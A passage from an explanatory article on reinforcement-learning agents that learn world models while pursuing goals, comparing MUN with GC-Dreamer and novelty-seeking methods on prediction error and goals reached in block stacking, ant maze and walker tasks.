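Blind agents trained in a single building with fixed coordinates learned nearly perfect routes there, with an average SPL of 0.99, and didn't follow walls. But they never reached the target in other buildings. The reward was the same as for the agents trained in many buildings, so the variety of buildings must have made the difference. An agent could memorise the routes in one building, but it had to learn how to find the walls when it trained in many.

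The study didn't train a blind agent with a novelty bonus, so it doesn't show whether a distance reward produces better maps than a reward for exploring.

### Practising inside a learned world model

Other agents learn an explicit world model while they pursue goals. Duan, Mao and Zhu (2024), in *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation*, describe a basic version called GC-Dreamer, which repeats three steps:

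1. The agent pursues a goal in the real environment and stores every transition.
2. The world model trains on the stored transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. The policy practises in the world model. It chooses an action, the model predicts the result, and the policy chooses again. Its reward is −D, where D is the learned distance from LEXA.

As in LEXA, the third step takes place in imagined episodes, so the agent doesn't have to move. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes these episodes as additional training data. They also let the agent plan in advance, so the finished policy can act immediately without searching through possible futures.

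The world model's predictions don't depend on the goal, but the choice of goals determines which transitions the agent stores, and therefore what the model can learn. Suppose an agent in the walled grid always starts in column 3, row 1 and has its goal in column 4, row 1. Once it has learned the route, it will mostly store steps down column 3 and up column 4. The model then has little data on steps up column 3 or down column 4. If the model predicts these steps badly, the policy will train on moves that don't work in the real grid.

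According to Duan and colleagues, such models poorly predict transitions that run backwards along a recorded path or lead from one recorded path to another. For example, a robot that has only practised stacking blocks has little data on unstacking them.

MUN has the agent travel between states it has already stored. In each of these episodes, the agent picks two stored states at random from a short list and pursues one after the other. MUN builds the list by looking for the actions that differ most from one another and taking the states in which they occurred. In the stacking task, these are often turning points, such as closing the gripper or letting go of a block. The agent also continues to practise the goals that come with the task.

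### More accurate models and more reachable goals

Duan and colleagues compared MUN with GC-Dreamer and two methods that seek novelty, MEGA-G and PEG-G. MEGA-G first goes to a rarely visited state, while PEG-G first goes to a state predicted to be a good starting point for exploration. Both then explore with a bonus for model disagreement.

The researchers measured how well each final world model predicted a single step, and how often each agent could travel between arbitrary states. The prediction errors are comparable only within a row. For the stacking task, the researchers chose 15 states by hand and used each as both a start and a goal, which gave 225 combinations, including some that required the robot to take a stack apart.

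| Task and measure | MUN | GC-Dreamer | PEG-G | MEGA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three blocks, prediction error | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.085 |
| Three blocks, goals reached | 95% | 56% | 47% | 42% |
| Ant maze, prediction error | 1.67 | 2.97 | 2.12 | 2.24 |
| Ant maze, goals reached | 96% | 75% | 93% | 94% |
| Two-legged walker, prediction error | 0.82 | 2.18 | 1.48 | 1.24 |
| Two-legged walker, goals reached | 89% | 67% | 62% | 81% |

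MUN had the most accurate model in all three tasks, and in three others involving a robot hand or a sliding puck. The comparison somewhat favours MUN, because the test transitions came from data stored by all the methods, including MUN and a variant of it. However, MUN also reached the most goals, a result that doesn't depend on the choice of test transitions.

A more accurate model didn't always help an agent reach many more goals. In the ant maze, the novelty-seeking agents had clearly larger prediction errors than MUN but reached nearly as many goals. With the blocks, they had larger prediction errors than GC-Dreamer and reached fewer goals. Seeking novelty may work better in a maze, where new places are often useful, than on a table, where a robot can scatter blocks in many new ways without learning to stack them.

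A variant of MUN picked its states at fixed time intervals instead of looking for distinctive actions. It reached 81% of goals with the blocks, 89% in the ant maze and 73% with the walker. So most of the improvement over GC-Dreamer in the first two tasks came from travelling between stored states, while the choice of states mattered more with the walker.

### Transitions that goal-reaching still misses

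Travelling back and forth works only if the agent can get back. In the puck task, the robot can't recover a puck that has slid out of reach. MUN doesn't filter out impossible goals, so the agent may attempt them. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't cover tasks like this, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other.

The list of states can also be poor. Duan and colleagues report that when actions are very complex or have little to do with the goal, MUN picks irrelevant states and collects a lot of useless data. A transition that no goal requires may also never enter the store. A novelty bonus could help, although it didn't lead to a better model with the blocks.

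The later *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) instead takes goals from recorded demonstrations and matches them to what the agent can currently do. The agent's attempts to reach these goals supply data for a world model of the same type, and the policy again trains in imagined episodes with a reward of −D. Some of these episodes start from states in the demonstrations, so the agent can practise the later stages of a task before it can reach them by itself. But demonstrations normally run from the start of a task to its end, so we expect the model to have the same trouble with backward transitions unless the agent's own attempts include such transitions.

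*Act2Goal* (2025) gives the goal to the world model as well as to the policy. The model predicts a series of images leading to the goal, and these guide a robot's actions. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean a model that gives the probable results of every action in every state. The model in *Act2Goal* doesn't have to meet that definition, because it can be useful without predicting what happens when the robot does something else.
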